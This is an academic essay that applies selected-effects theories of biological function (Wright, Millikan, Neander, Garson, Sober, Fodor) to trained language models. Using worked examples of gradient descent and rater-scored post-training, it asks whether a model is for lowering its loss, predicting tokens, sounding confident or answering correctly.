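# What a Trained Model Is For: Choosing Between Lowering the Loss, Tracking a Proxy and Serving Its Designers

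## Functions that come from selection, and how training might confer them

A thing's function, in the sense philosophers of biology have debated since the 1970s, is what it is for. Hearts are for pumping blood, and kidneys are for filtering it. Such a claim distinguishes a thing's function from its by-products and sets a standard that the thing can meet or miss. A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from automatic adjustment on data rather than from hand-written rules. People who build or study these models often need to make similar claims about what a model, or some part of it, is for.

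The designers of a question-answering model might train it first on a very large body of text and then on scores that human raters gave its answers. The designers want correct answers. The raters mostly want them too, but they also give higher marks to answers that sound confident. If the model then gives a confident wrong answer, something in it may have failed to do its job. Or the model may have done exactly what training fitted it to do, even though its designers dislike the result. Deciding between these explanations takes a theory of where functions come from and some idea of what training does to a model.

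### What makes pumping the function of the heart

A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping sound and adds a few hundred grams to the body. Most people would say that the heart is for pumping only, and the selected-effects theory of function gives a historical reason. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and bred more than animals whose hearts pumped badly, so pumping helps explain why hearts exist today. The thumping was just a side effect. A thing's selected-effects function is the effect that explains why natural selection, or a similar process, kept or copied things of that kind.

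The idea comes from a 1973 article by the philosopher Larry Wright, who took a thing's function to be, roughly, an effect that explains why the thing is there. Much of the later literature refined this definition (Godfrey-Smith 1993, *Functions*), which was too broad. If a gas hose leaks, and the leak lasts because the gas poisons anyone who comes to mend it, then the leak is there because of what it does, yet nobody thinks its function is to poison repairers. Ruth Millikan's 1984 version of the theory ties functions to copying. On her account, a thing has its function because of what its ancestors did, and because their doing it helped to produce more of the same. This excludes cases like the leak, which has no ancestors.

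*Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) gives an often-quoted definition of the proper function of an organism's part. The function is whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, directly or through relatives, and thereby caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping meets both conditions. Later authors have added that the selection should be fairly recent, since a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying, even if its distant ancestors used their forelimbs to fly.

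A trait's effect can help explain why the trait exists, even though causes come before their effects. The philosopher Justin Garson illustrates this with zebras. On the leading hypothesis, stripes deter biting flies, because tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces. If so, zebras today have stripes partly because stripes protected earlier zebras from flies, which helped them outbreed plain ones. The explanation doesn't run backwards in time, because those flies were deterred generations before today's stripes existed.

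Defining functions by history also allows for malfunction, which means failing to do what one has the function of doing. This differs from doing something unwanted, which a thing can do while functioning perfectly. A damaged pineal gland may be unable to secrete melatonin, but secreting it is still the gland's function because earlier pineal glands were selected for doing so. For Garson, a trait has a function because of its past, but whether it can perform that function depends on its present condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) treats the standard that a malfunctioning trait fails to meet as descriptive. Without further premises, it does not follow that anyone ought to want the gland to work.

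The best-known rival theory leaves history out. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some complex activity of the larger system under study. *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains that, on this causal-role view, a heart's contraction and the pressure waves it generates both count as functions, because the heart does both within the body. The view fits much of how biologists talk, but it has trouble with malfunction. If a part's functions are a subset of what it is actually disposed to do, then a heart that can no longer pump no longer has the function of pumping, so it can't be failing at it. Some supporters of Cummins reply that biology can manage without a notion of malfunction, and others define abnormal functioning as whatever is statistically unusual for parts of that type. The statistical definition would work badly for trained models,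 because every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same faults, which makes those faults typical. Selected effects are the better starting point for deciding whether a confident wrong answer counts as a malfunction.

### How a language model gets its weights

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of them. The model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), runs the arithmetic, and produces a probability for every possible next token. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "The cat sat on the", where the candidates for the next token include "mat", "banana" and "aardvark". To write at length, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the arithmetic again.

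A language model's weights start out random, and its predictions are useless. Pretraining, the first stage of training, improves them using a large amount of existing text. The training program gives the model the beginning of a passage and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually follows. For example, the token after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own" is "way". The result is a single number called the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the training target. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the model gave "way" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. At 0.9 it is about 0.11, and at 1 it is zero.

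The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would reduce the loss, and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient, and gradient descent consists in repeatedly changing each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, writes the rule as

s → s − η∇L

where s stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient. The gradient points uphill, hence the minus sign. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

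A single weight w with the loss (w − 3)² illustrates gradient descent. The loss is lowest at w = 3. If w starts at 1, the loss is 4 and the slope is −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves w to 1.4 and lowers the loss to 2.56. The slope there is −3.2, so the next step moves w to 1.72. The steps shrink as w approaches 3, where the slope is zero and w stops changing. Real training adjusts billions of weights at once and uses a fresh random sample of the data for each step. The method is called stochastic gradient descent because of this random sampling.

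A pretrained model continues text, which doesn't make it very good at answering questions, because a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. The later stages of training are called post-training, and a common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes how this works in OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. A second network, the reward model, is trained on human judgments of the model's answers and then scores answers in place of the human reviewers. In other cases the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

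Either way the model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. In the simplest methods the change to the weights is

η(r − b)∇log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the answer it produced, r is the score, and b is a baseline such as the average score. An answer that beats the baseline becomes more probable, and an answer that falls short of it becomes less probable.

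### Matching training to selection

Nothing reproduces during training, so the comparison with hearts and stripes needs an argument. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that in both natural selection and training, things persist because of their effects. Natural selection spreads traits whose effects help their bearers reproduce, while training preserves combinations of weights with the right effects and modifies those with the wrong effects. Butlin identifies five elements in any such process, each with a counterpart in a neural network.

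| Element | Natural selection | Pretraining | Post-training on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity with features that can change | A population and its inherited traits | The network and its weights | The same network and weights |
| Environment | Food, predators, climate | The collected text and the program that computes the loss | The questions and the raters or reward model |
| Inputs | The conditions facing each generation | The beginning of a passage | A question |
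| Outputs | What the organisms do | Probabilities for the next token | An answer |
| Feedback | How many offspring they leave | The loss on the true next token | The score |

A feature gains a function when training stabilises it, meaning that the feature stops changing much because its effects bring about the right feedback. Its function is to produce the effect that stabilised it. Butlin gives the example of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity inside the network comes to accompany pictures of pandas. Weights that let this pattern produce the output "panda" tend to survive further training, because "panda" is the correct label for those pictures. So on this account, parts of a model can have functions as well as the whole, much as biologists give functions to the heart's valves and chambers as well as to the heart.

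The comparison with animals is weakest for outputs. An animal's behaviour changes its surroundings, whereas a prediction in pretraining affects only the loss. As Butlin acknowledges, it doesn't change the text or influence which passage comes next. Butlin considers an effect on the loss enough for functions, but attributes goals only to systems whose outputs were selected for their contribution to later reward.

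Butlin builds here on a 2018 proposal by Nicholas Shea. Shea offered a short list of processes that can stabilise a feature through its effects and so give it a function, including natural selection and learning from feedback. He chose a list over a single general formula that would count hearts as having functions but not gas leaks. He included learning because in nature, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that bring about outcomes robustly, often using internal representations. Butlin adds that the capacity to learn always comes from evolution or design, so learning processes have functions of their own before they confer any. A list can look tailored to its examples, but this one treats learning as a separate source of functions, so someone who accepts it can grant functions to a trained network without first proving that training is a kind of natural selection.

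Garson prefers a single definition, and reaches it by dropping the requirement that traits be copied. Neurons do not reproduce, but some outlast others because of their size, shape or connections. An infant may find that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and so make a habit of the piercing cry. In both cases, an effect explains why something persisted, and that thing can later fail to have the effect. The selected-effects theory was adopted because it explains why a trait is present and allows for malfunction, so Garson considers the copying requirement arbitrary. On the revised theory, an activity is a trait's function if it led to the trait being copied more, or retained longer, than the alternatives in a population.

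The weights of a network do undergo retention, but Garson's definition also requires that retention happen "in a population", and a network may not meet that condition. The condition is meant to exclude cases such as rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, but no biologist would say that the hardness is for resisting erosion, or that a rock has malfunctioned when it wears away. Garson first answered that beach rocks do not form a population, since the wearing of one makes no difference to the others. Critics then pointed to rocks that do affect one another, by smashing together in a rockfall or grinding in a rock tumbler. Garson's latest definition therefore requires individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects through their use of common resources, as animals do around a pool of water. Rocks use no such resource, and it is not obvious that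 successive states of a single network do either.

### One network and no rivals

The main doubt about treating training as selection is that the trained weights were never selected from competing alternatives. Natural selection works on variants that exist side by side, some of which do better than others. Gradient descent adjusts a single network by computing which small change would lower the loss and making that change.

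Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar objection, that mutations are random while weights move in the direction of lower loss. They hold that the difference is irrelevant to theories that derive meaning from function, because either kind of optimisation gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. But a clear goal is poor evidence of selection, since someone who builds a thermostat also gives it one, and need not use selection to do so.

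Arthur argues that selection does not need rivals. One example, adapted from Richard Dawkins, is a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels and a 23-letter target phrase. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years, on average, to produce the phrase. If each wheel locks when it hits the right letter, the expected time falls to around ten minutes. There is only one lock and it never reproduces, but it accumulates correct letters because they stay in place. Arthur calls this cumulative selection and says it requires that features vary, that some states last longer than others, and that each state resemble the one before it in how long it tends to last.

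On Arthur's reading, stochastic gradient descent meets these conditions. Each update varies the weights. Weights far from their best values have steep gradients and change quickly, while weights close to their best values hardly move. A small learning rate keeps each state similar to the last. Some object that the gradient biases the variation, but Arthur replies that selective breeding is also biased and still counts as selection. This comparison addresses the bias but not the missing rivals, since a breeder chooses among actual puppies. The combination lock example is relevant to the rivals. Arthur's conditions also help with the beach example. Erosion sorts existing rocks and supplies no new kinds, so it resembles what Arthur calls a sieve, which does not meet the conditions. If that is right, the theory can exclude rocks without requiring a population.

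This defence has a gap, because a weight can persist without being useful. Some weights make no difference to the loss, so their gradient is zero and gradient descent does not change them. Training can also slow down on a plateau, where weights barely change even though the loss is still high. Persistence alone should not give a weight a function in these cases. The weight needs to have persisted because of what it did, a condition that Wright and his successors insisted on from the start.

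Many weights plausibly meet that condition. Each training step rests on a calculation of what a change would do, before the changed weights have done anything, but those weights are then used on later samples of text. Where they make predictions worse, later steps change them again. By the end of a long run, a useful weight has its value partly because of how it affected predictions on the many passages processed after earlier changes to it. Later damage to the network can stop the weight from having those effects, so it can also malfunction.

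*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) offers another reply, locating the missing variants inside the network. The random starting weights contain many different patterns, and gradient descent amplifies those that reduce error at the expense of the rest. This has some appeal for very large networks, which begin with far more weights than they need, although a pattern inside a network is much less clearly an individual than a zebra is. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière find it "less clear" that models undergo the relevant kind of selection, beyond the choices engineers make in producing any artefact, but they note that some prominent theories count learning as enough to confer functions. This is Shea's approach again, and it leaves the doubt about selection unresolved.

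The case for selection is stronger in reinforcement learning, which works by something close to trial and error. Suppose the question-answering model gives three answers when asked for the capital of Australia: a flat "Canberra", a hedged "I think it may be Canberra", and a flat "Sydney". A rater gives them 9, 4 and 2. The average is 5, so the update makes the flat "Canberra" more likely and the other two less likely, even though one of those was correct. These answers are rivals, since the model produced all three and one gained at the expense of the others. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so the answers also share a limited supply, which at least resembles the common resources in Garson's definition. The update still reaches the weights through a gradient, but it strengthens something the model did, as with the infant's cry.

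The case for selection is therefore stronger for post-training on scores than for pretraining, where it depends on Arthur's broad notion of selection or on Shea's decision to count learning separately. Both can be disputed, but together they are good enough to adopt the working assumption that training can confer functions. Which functions it confers is still an open question. The flat answer "Canberra" was correct, sounded confident and pleased a rater, and we cannot tell from its score alone which of these training selected for.

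## Listing the functions a trained model could have

If a rater gives the question-answering model a 9 for the unhedged answer "Canberra", the model's function could be to answer correctly, sound sure, please raters or predict text. Some people only appear to disagree about such cases, because one means the whole model and another means part of it, or one is thinking of pretraining and the other of training on raters' scores. It helps to choose either the whole model or one part, at a single stage of training, and list its possible functions before defending any of them.

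### Fixing the item and the stage of training

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine SmartCredit, a neural network that gives loan applicants a score from 1 to 1,000. An applicant, Lucie, gets 550 and asks what the number means. The bank can tell her that it estimates how creditworthy she is. Lucie then points to one neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that means. The bank replies that no single neuron's output means anything and only the network as a whole assesses credit. Lucie is sceptical, and the bank may well be wrong. But knowing what the whole network is for doesn't tell anyone what the neuron is for, just as knowing that a heart is for pumping blood doesn't tell anyone that its valves are for stopping blood from flowing back.

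In the question-answering model, three kinds of things could have a function: the whole model, a component, or an output habit. A component is a pattern of activity inside the network together with the weights that produce it. An output habit, such as answering without hedging, may depend on many components at once.

Researchers have found components with fairly definite effects. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* describes an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick asked language models for the capital of Poland. At certain layers the models added a particular list of numbers to their internal activity. They answered "Warsaw" with this addition and "Poland" without it. Inserting the same numbers while a model was processing "China" could make it answer "Beijing", but sometimes the insertion only moved the right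 city up the model's ranking, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

The stage of training matters because different training gives the same network different functions. SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. Cappelen and Dever point out that the same starting network could have become a program for guessing people's politics or favourite films if it had been trained on other data. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares the stages of a language model's training with the history of two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. When children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 began as a product for displacing water, and many people now use it as a lubricant, but the maker seems to have changed the basic formula very little.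 Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that WD-40 is still a water displacer, because new uses change a product's function only if they also guide its further development. By that standard, a model can have one function at the end of pretraining and another after training on raters' feedback, so a list of candidate functions should state which stage it covers.

### Links in one chain

Suppose the question-answering model has a component that becomes active when a question contains names that were common in the pretraining text. "Australia" activates it, and the name of an obscure village does not. This "familiar-name feature" has a chain of effects:

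1. It becomes active at "What is the capital of Australia?"
2. It raises the probability of tokens that begin a flat answer, such as "Canberra", and lowers the probability of hedges, such as "I think".
3. In pretraining, this lowers the loss on passages where a flat answer does come next. In post-training, it makes flat answers more frequent, and the raters score them highly.
4. Gradient descent keeps the weights that produce the feature, or strengthens them.
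5. Users who ask about familiar subjects get direct answers. Most of these are correct, because the model has learned most about the subjects that its training text discussed most. The designers wanted such answers.

Step 4 is the selection, and the other steps supply candidates for what the feature is for. The answers in step 5 reach users after training, so they cannot explain why training kept the feature. They belong on the list only if something similar happened earlier, for instance if raters gave correct answers high scores because they were correct, or if the designers' plans count in some other way.

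Chains like this are common in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from a 1995 paper by Neander, in which selection favoured an altered form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, in a population of antelopes. The altered protein increased oxygen uptake, which let the antelopes move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture in summer. They were then better fed, more resistant to disease, better at escaping predators and more attractive to mates, so they survived and reproduced more. All of these effects, from the oxygen uptake to the offspring, caused selection to favour the protein. Each helped to bring about the next, so none is a by-product like the thumping of the heart.

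Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, follows Neander in ordering candidate functions by the phrase "in order to". The antelopes' blood takes up more oxygen in order to let them climb, and they climb in order to graze. Fagerberg and Garson compare such a chain to a concertina, which can be squeezed shut or drawn out. A heart specialist may describe the heart's function by its nearest effects, while someone with other interests includes more of the later ones. To choose among these functions, Neander favours the near end of the chain, whereas Millikan looks further along it, to what the user of an internal state needs.

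The chain's length is also open to dispute at both ends. At the near end, one could call a language model a number cruncher, since all it does is arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues reject this description because the training objective concerned tokens, and the arithmetic was only the means. At the far end, one could add that good answers attract subscribers and that subscriptions pay for the next model. The idea of a chain allows this, but effects further along the chain depend more on things other than the model.

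### Properties that always occur together

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and usually gets a fly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this case to raise a separate difficulty. Suppose that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Fodor knew this was unrealistic, but if it were so, snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have brought past frogs the same meals. The history of selection would then seem to fit both descriptions of what the frog's detector is for.

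The two descriptions still mean different things. In *Fodor Against Darwinism*, Fodor compares "selected for" with "believes that". Someone can believe that the neighbour is at the door without believing that a burglar is, even if the neighbour is a burglar. Similarly, Fodor argues, a mechanism selected for catching flies is not thereby selected for catching "ambient black nuisances", even if the nuisances and the flies are always the same things. A theory of function therefore has to specify which description is right, and counting successful snaps won't settle that question.

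Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows that two descriptions of a mechanism's function can give the same contribution to fitness even when the properties they name don't always occur together. He imagines a creature called Democritus, with a mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby and makes Democritus eat it. Most such things are peaches, which are nourishing. Suppose Democritus meets 40 peaches and 10 other orange, round things. Each peach adds 5 units of fitness, each of the others reduces fitness by 1, and nothing else affects it. If the mechanism is a peach detector, it has 40 hits worth 200 units and 10 false alarms that take away 10, for a total of 190. If it is a detector of orange, round things, the 10 false alarms count as hits too, so it has 50 hits worth an average of 3.8 units each, and the total is still 190.

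The problem of telling flies from small, dark things also arises for the question-answering model. If every correct answer the raters saw had sounded confident, and every confident answer had been correct, then habits of answering correctly and answering confidently would have earned the same scores. In the earlier example, however, the raters gave a 4 to the correct but hedged "I think it may be Canberra" and a 2 to the confident but wrong "Sydney". Sober's distinction between selection for a property and selection of whatever accompanies it can be applied when the properties occur separately like this. Pretraining text also separates some properties that usually go together. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* suggests that "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often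 with Lagos than with its capital, so a model that merely reproduced common pairings would get those capitals wrong.

Examples of this kind help with the frog but not with the antelope. An antelope that took up more oxygen but found no better pasture would show that the first effect can occur without the second, but not which of them the haemoglobin is for. Selection favoured the protein for both effects, because taking up more oxygen helped antelopes find better pasture. So even if a training set perfectly separated correct answers from confident ones, it would not settle whether the familiar-name feature is for recognising names, raising the probability of certain tokens or earning good scores.

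### Near and distant causes

The antelope's haemoglobin has a chain of effects. In 1986 the philosopher Fred Dretske drew attention to a similar problem with the conditions that an internal state responds to. Some ocean bacteria cannot live in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which align with magnetic north and steer them down towards sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die. This looks like a natural case of error, in which the magnetosomes indicate safe sediment where there is none. But their function could also be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly after the person with the magnet changed it.

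The bacteria can detect the sediment only through the magnetic field, so selection for tracking one was also selection for tracking the other. A second sense would do little to settle which one their function is to track. If the bacteria also detected darkness, their history would still fit the claim that the function was to indicate either magnetic north or darkness. Dretske answered that a creature can definitely represent something distant only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, so that no fixed list of nearer signs will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that philosophers dispute whether this works.

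The familiar-name feature can cause a similar error. Suppose a user asks where an invented chemist with a very common first name and surname was born. The names activate the feature, and the model states a birthplace without hedging. The feature worked correctly in unusual conditions if its function is to respond to common names, but it malfunctioned if its function is to detect subjects the model knows about. In training, common names were the only, or at least the main, evidence that the model had learned about a subject, so the feature tracked those subjects by tracking the names.

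Dretske's condition gives a mixed result here. During training, the set of words that activate the feature keeps changing, which is some reason to describe the feature by the more distant condition. After training, the weights are fixed, so the set of inputs that activate the feature is fixed too, though enormous. Someone who prefers the nearer description can point to that set.

### Whether lowering the loss is a function at all

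The function that many people think of first is lowering the loss, because that is what gradient descent does. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a configuration of weights has its function because of its role in minimising the loss, and they compare this to how biological traits persist when they raise fitness. Grzankowski and colleagues make the comparison more exact for a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which each successful response gains weight in proportion to its reward. If we treat the weights as population shares and the rewards as fitness, the same process describes a population in which successful types leave more offspring.

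However, the comparison with fitness counts against treating lowering the loss as a component's function. Every adaptation raised fitness, so biologists don't list "raising fitness" as the function of the heart or the kidneys, since that wouldn't distinguish one organ from another. On Neander's definition, an effect must contribute to fitness to be a function, but we still have to identify which effect a part's function is. Similarly, any feature that training kept because of its effects must have lowered the loss or raised the score, including both the familiar-name feature and a feature that closes brackets in computer code.

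Another drawback of the loss is that it is usually not computed once a model is deployed, whereas animals go on reproducing, so a heart can still contribute to fitness. When a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, there is usually no target token to compare the answer with. A component whose function was to lower the loss could then neither perform that function nor fail at it, so we could not use that function to decide whether a confident wrong answer was a malfunction.

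One reply is to treat a function as a disposition that selection favoured, instead of as an effect, an option the Stanford Encyclopedia notes. A model can be disposed to assign high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next, and would show a low loss if anyone measured it. On this view, a model can succeed or fail while it is in use, but the view doesn't help to tell the components apart.

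The case for listing "lowering the loss" as a function is stronger for the whole model than for its components. There is only one whole model, so it doesn't matter that all its parts share this function. Engineers also commonly train several versions of a model and keep one that has a low loss on text set aside for testing, in which case they selected that whole model for its low loss. The loss also distinguishes between models once its target is specified. SmartCredit's loss measured the distance from human credit assessments, and a language model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. But once the target is specified, "predicting the next token" covers everything "lowering the loss" did and is more informative. It is reasonable to keep the function on the list for the whole model in that more specific form, and to remove it for components.

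### One fall in the loss under several descriptions

In gradient-based training the system gets its score from individual pairs of inputs and outputs, as *The New Associationism* (2026) emphasises. A single pretraining example therefore shows how little the loss records. Suppose that a quiz book in the training text asks for the capital of Australia and the next token is "Canberra". The usual loss for such predictions is the cross-entropy,

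L = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i, and qᵢ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other token. All the terms but one disappear, so L is the negative logarithm used earlier, −ln p, with p the probability of "Canberra". Before some stretch of training the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, so the loss was −ln 0.2 = 1.609. Afterwards the probability is 0.5 and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The loss on this example has fallen by 0.916.

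This one improvement is a success under at least six descriptions. A later answer may be a success under some of them and a failure under others. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* gives an imaginary example in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, few people hear of it, and a model trained before the move keeps answering "Warsaw".

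| Description of what the model is for | Why 0.5 for "Canberra" is better than 0.2 | "Warsaw" after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the loss | The loss is 0.693 instead of 1.609 | No verdict, unless someone computes a loss |
| Predicting the next token | "Canberra" is the next token | Success, since most people still write it |
| Matching a question with a word that writers pair with it | Quiz books pair "Canberra" with this question | Success |
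| Answering flatly when a name is familiar | "Canberra" is a flat answer | Success |
| Naming the actual capital | Canberra is the capital | Failure |
| Giving the designers a reliable question-answerer | A reliable one would answer "Canberra" | Failure |

Post-training adds more possible functions, such as pleasing a rater. A rater who had not heard about Kraków would give "Warsaw" a high score, so the answer would still be a success if the model's function were to please raters. The scores are no better than the loss for identifying the model's function, because the update depends only on how far an answer's score exceeded the average, not on why the rater liked it.

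"Naming the actual capital" should stay on the list for pretraining until someone has examined what training selected the model to do. Some people would remove it on the grounds that a program that sees only text cannot have learned about anything but text, but *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) disputes that inference. A statistical analysis can recover properties that its data never state. Early word-prediction networks placed "man" and "woman" about as far apart, and in roughly the same direction, as "king" and "queen", though nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine. This doesn't show that a pretrained model tracks capitals and not only the words for them, or that training selected it for doing so.

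The loss can't be used to choose between the descriptions, because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. The probability of "Canberra" rose by 0.3, which lowers the loss on this example by 0.916 regardless of which other tokens lost probability. The 0.3 may have come from "Sydney", so that the model is now less likely to make a factual error, or from "Possibly" and "I", so that it hedges less but has learned no geography.

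## Finding out which effects training selected for

The loss can fall because the question-answering model learned some geography or merely because it stopped hedging. To find out what training selected for, we need to know which property of the answers caused the good results and which properties only accompanied it. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew this distinction in 1984 and illustrated it with a child's toy.

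### Small balls and green balls

The toy is a cylinder with three levels. Two layers with holes separate the levels, and the holes in the upper layer are larger. A child puts in balls of three sizes and shakes the toy. The small balls fall to the bottom, the medium ones stop in the middle and the large ones stay on top. Suppose the small balls are all green and the others are not. In Sober's terms, there was selection of both small balls and green balls, since everything at the bottom is both small and green. But there was selection for smallness only, because size got the balls through the holes and colour made no difference.

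Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, explains how to test for the distinction. A large green ball would not have reached the bottom, but a small ball of some other colour would have. The same reasoning works for a polar bear's thick coat, which is both warm and heavy. A heavy coat that let in the cold would not have helped bears survive, but a light, warm one would have, so there was selection for warmth and only selection of weight.

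The question-answering model's confident answers tend to be short because hedges take up words. If the raters like confidence and don't care about length, post-training will still make the answers shorter. To check, one could show raters a long confident answer and a short hedged one. If they rate the long one higher, there was selection for confidence but only selection of brevity, and brevity can come off the list of candidate functions.

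### Why the test fails on a chain of effects

Many philosophers hoped that the same test would settle what a frog's fly detector is for. According to Artiga, they argued that the detector would not have evolved if the small dark things in front of ancestral frogs had been pellets, and that if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles instead. They concluded that the detector must be for flies. Millikan used similar reasoning to conclude instead that it is for food, because flies mattered to frogs only as food.

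In a 1995 paper, Goode and Griffiths pointed out that this reasoning has no natural stopping place. If food had not raised fitness, selection would not have favoured catching it. By the same test, the frog's detector is for detecting whatever raises fitness, and so is every other detector in nature. Similarly, training would not have favoured a model's correct answers if they had not lowered the loss or raised the score. Every component would then be for lowering the loss or raising the score, and we would learn nothing about any particular component.

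Goode and Griffiths concluded that the test works only between properties that compete at the same level of explanation, such as warmth and weight. They compared the relation between warmth and fitness to the relation between being red and being coloured. A toy that let only red balls through would select for redness and also for a colour, so nobody would need to choose between the two descriptions. On their view, a neuroanatomist can correctly say that the frog detects moving dark dots, and an ecologist can correctly say that it detects flies.

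Artiga objects that the comparison with colour doesn't hold. A red ball must have a colour, so we can't test redness without colour. But a coat can be warm without raising fitness, and something can be dark and moving without being a fly. Artiga still agrees that the frog argument misuses Sober's distinction, because Sober's analysis does not support the comparisons the argument relies on. The frog case also differs from the polar bear case. We can test the coat by imagining another coat on the same bear in the same climate, but to imagine flies that look like red triangles, we have to give the frog a different detector, and what that detector would have been for is poor evidence about the one that frogs have.

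Artiga is right about the logic, but Goode and Griffiths' warning still applies to chains of effects. An earlier effect in a chain helps only by producing a later one, so the test will always favour the later effect. The extra oxygen in the antelopes' blood would have been little use without the better pasture, as would the pasture without the offspring. Because the test favours the last effect in every chain, it cannot show that the last effect is the function in a particular case. We can therefore use Sober's distinction to rule out brevity, but not to choose between responding to familiar names, producing flat answers and earning high scores.

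### Properties that always coincide

Fodor's objection concerns properties that always occur together, as being a fly and being small, dark and moving do in the surroundings imagined for the frog. A human breeder could still select for one property and not the other, because a breeder can think about cases that never arise. Fodor argued that natural selection cannot do this, because it has no mind.

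Sober's toy suggests an answer, since it has no mind either. If every small ball ever made were green, the balls would still pass through the holes because of their size, not their colour. We know this from how the holes work, even without seeing a small red ball. So size and colour can differ in what they cause even if no past case has separated them.

A related reply is that a system cannot have been selected for a sensitivity it never had. Leopard frogs see poorly, and Artiga notes that they can't distinguish flies from bees, pellets or other small things that cast a moving shadow. If ancestral frogs were the same, none had a detector that responded to flies and ignored pellets, so selection could only favour detectors that responded to size, darkness and movement.

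This reply matters for the question-answering model, which has no direct access to Australia. At most, something inside the model varies with correctness, such as how consistently its training text named one city as the capital. Suppose researchers examined the model before post-training and found no internal difference between correct and incorrect answers of equal confidence. Then the raters' scores could not have strengthened an existing sensitivity to correctness, however many correct answers they rewarded. Training might still create such a sensitivity, so researchers would have to repeat the check during training.

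The reply rules out some candidates but doesn't establish the rest, because a model may be sensitive to both properties. Someone could also object that frogs were sensitive to flies through the flies' darkness and movement. Whether this indirect sensitivity counts is part of the dispute between near and distant descriptions, and facts about the frog's eye don't settle it.

### A score with two weights

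A small calculation shows how much of this one can recover from a record of training. Suppose a program predicts whether raters will approve of an answer. It has two inputs, each equal to 1 or 0, for whether the answer is correct and whether it is confident. Its score is

s = w₁ × correct + w₂ × confident

Both weights start at zero. The raters approve of every answer in the training set, so the target is always 1. The loss is half the squared error, ½(1 − s)², so its slope with respect to each weight is −(1 − s) times that weight's input.

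If all 100 answers are both correct and confident, the two weights have the same slope at every step, so they rise together and settle at 0.5 each. Any two weights that add up to 1 would fit these answers perfectly, but the split is even because the weights started equal. If w₁ had started at 0.4 and w₂ at zero, they would have settled at 0.7 and 0.3.

Now suppose that 10 of the 100 answers are confident but wrong, and the raters approve of them anyway. At the start, the average gradient has size 1.0 for the weight on confidence and 0.9 for the weight on correctness, because the correctness input is 1 for only 90 answers. With a learning rate of 0.1 and all 100 answers used in every step, the weights change as follows.

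| Step | Weight on correctness | Weight on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Final values | 0 | 1 |

For about the first twenty steps, the 90 correct answers raise both weights. By then those answers score very slightly over 1, while the 10 wrong ones score only 0.56. The wrong answers keep raising the weight on confidence, which would push the correct answers further above their target, so gradient descent also lowers both weights a little. The weight on confidence still rises overall, but the weight on correctness falls because the wrong answers do nothing to raise it. Only the final weights, 1 on confidence and 0 on correctness, give all 100 answers the right score.

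By step 20 the average loss had already fallen from 0.5 to about 0.01, and the weights on correctness and confidence had both contributed to that fall. Someone who looked only at the final weights might still conclude that correctness had never mattered, and from the first gradients alone they would conclude that training favoured the two almost equally.

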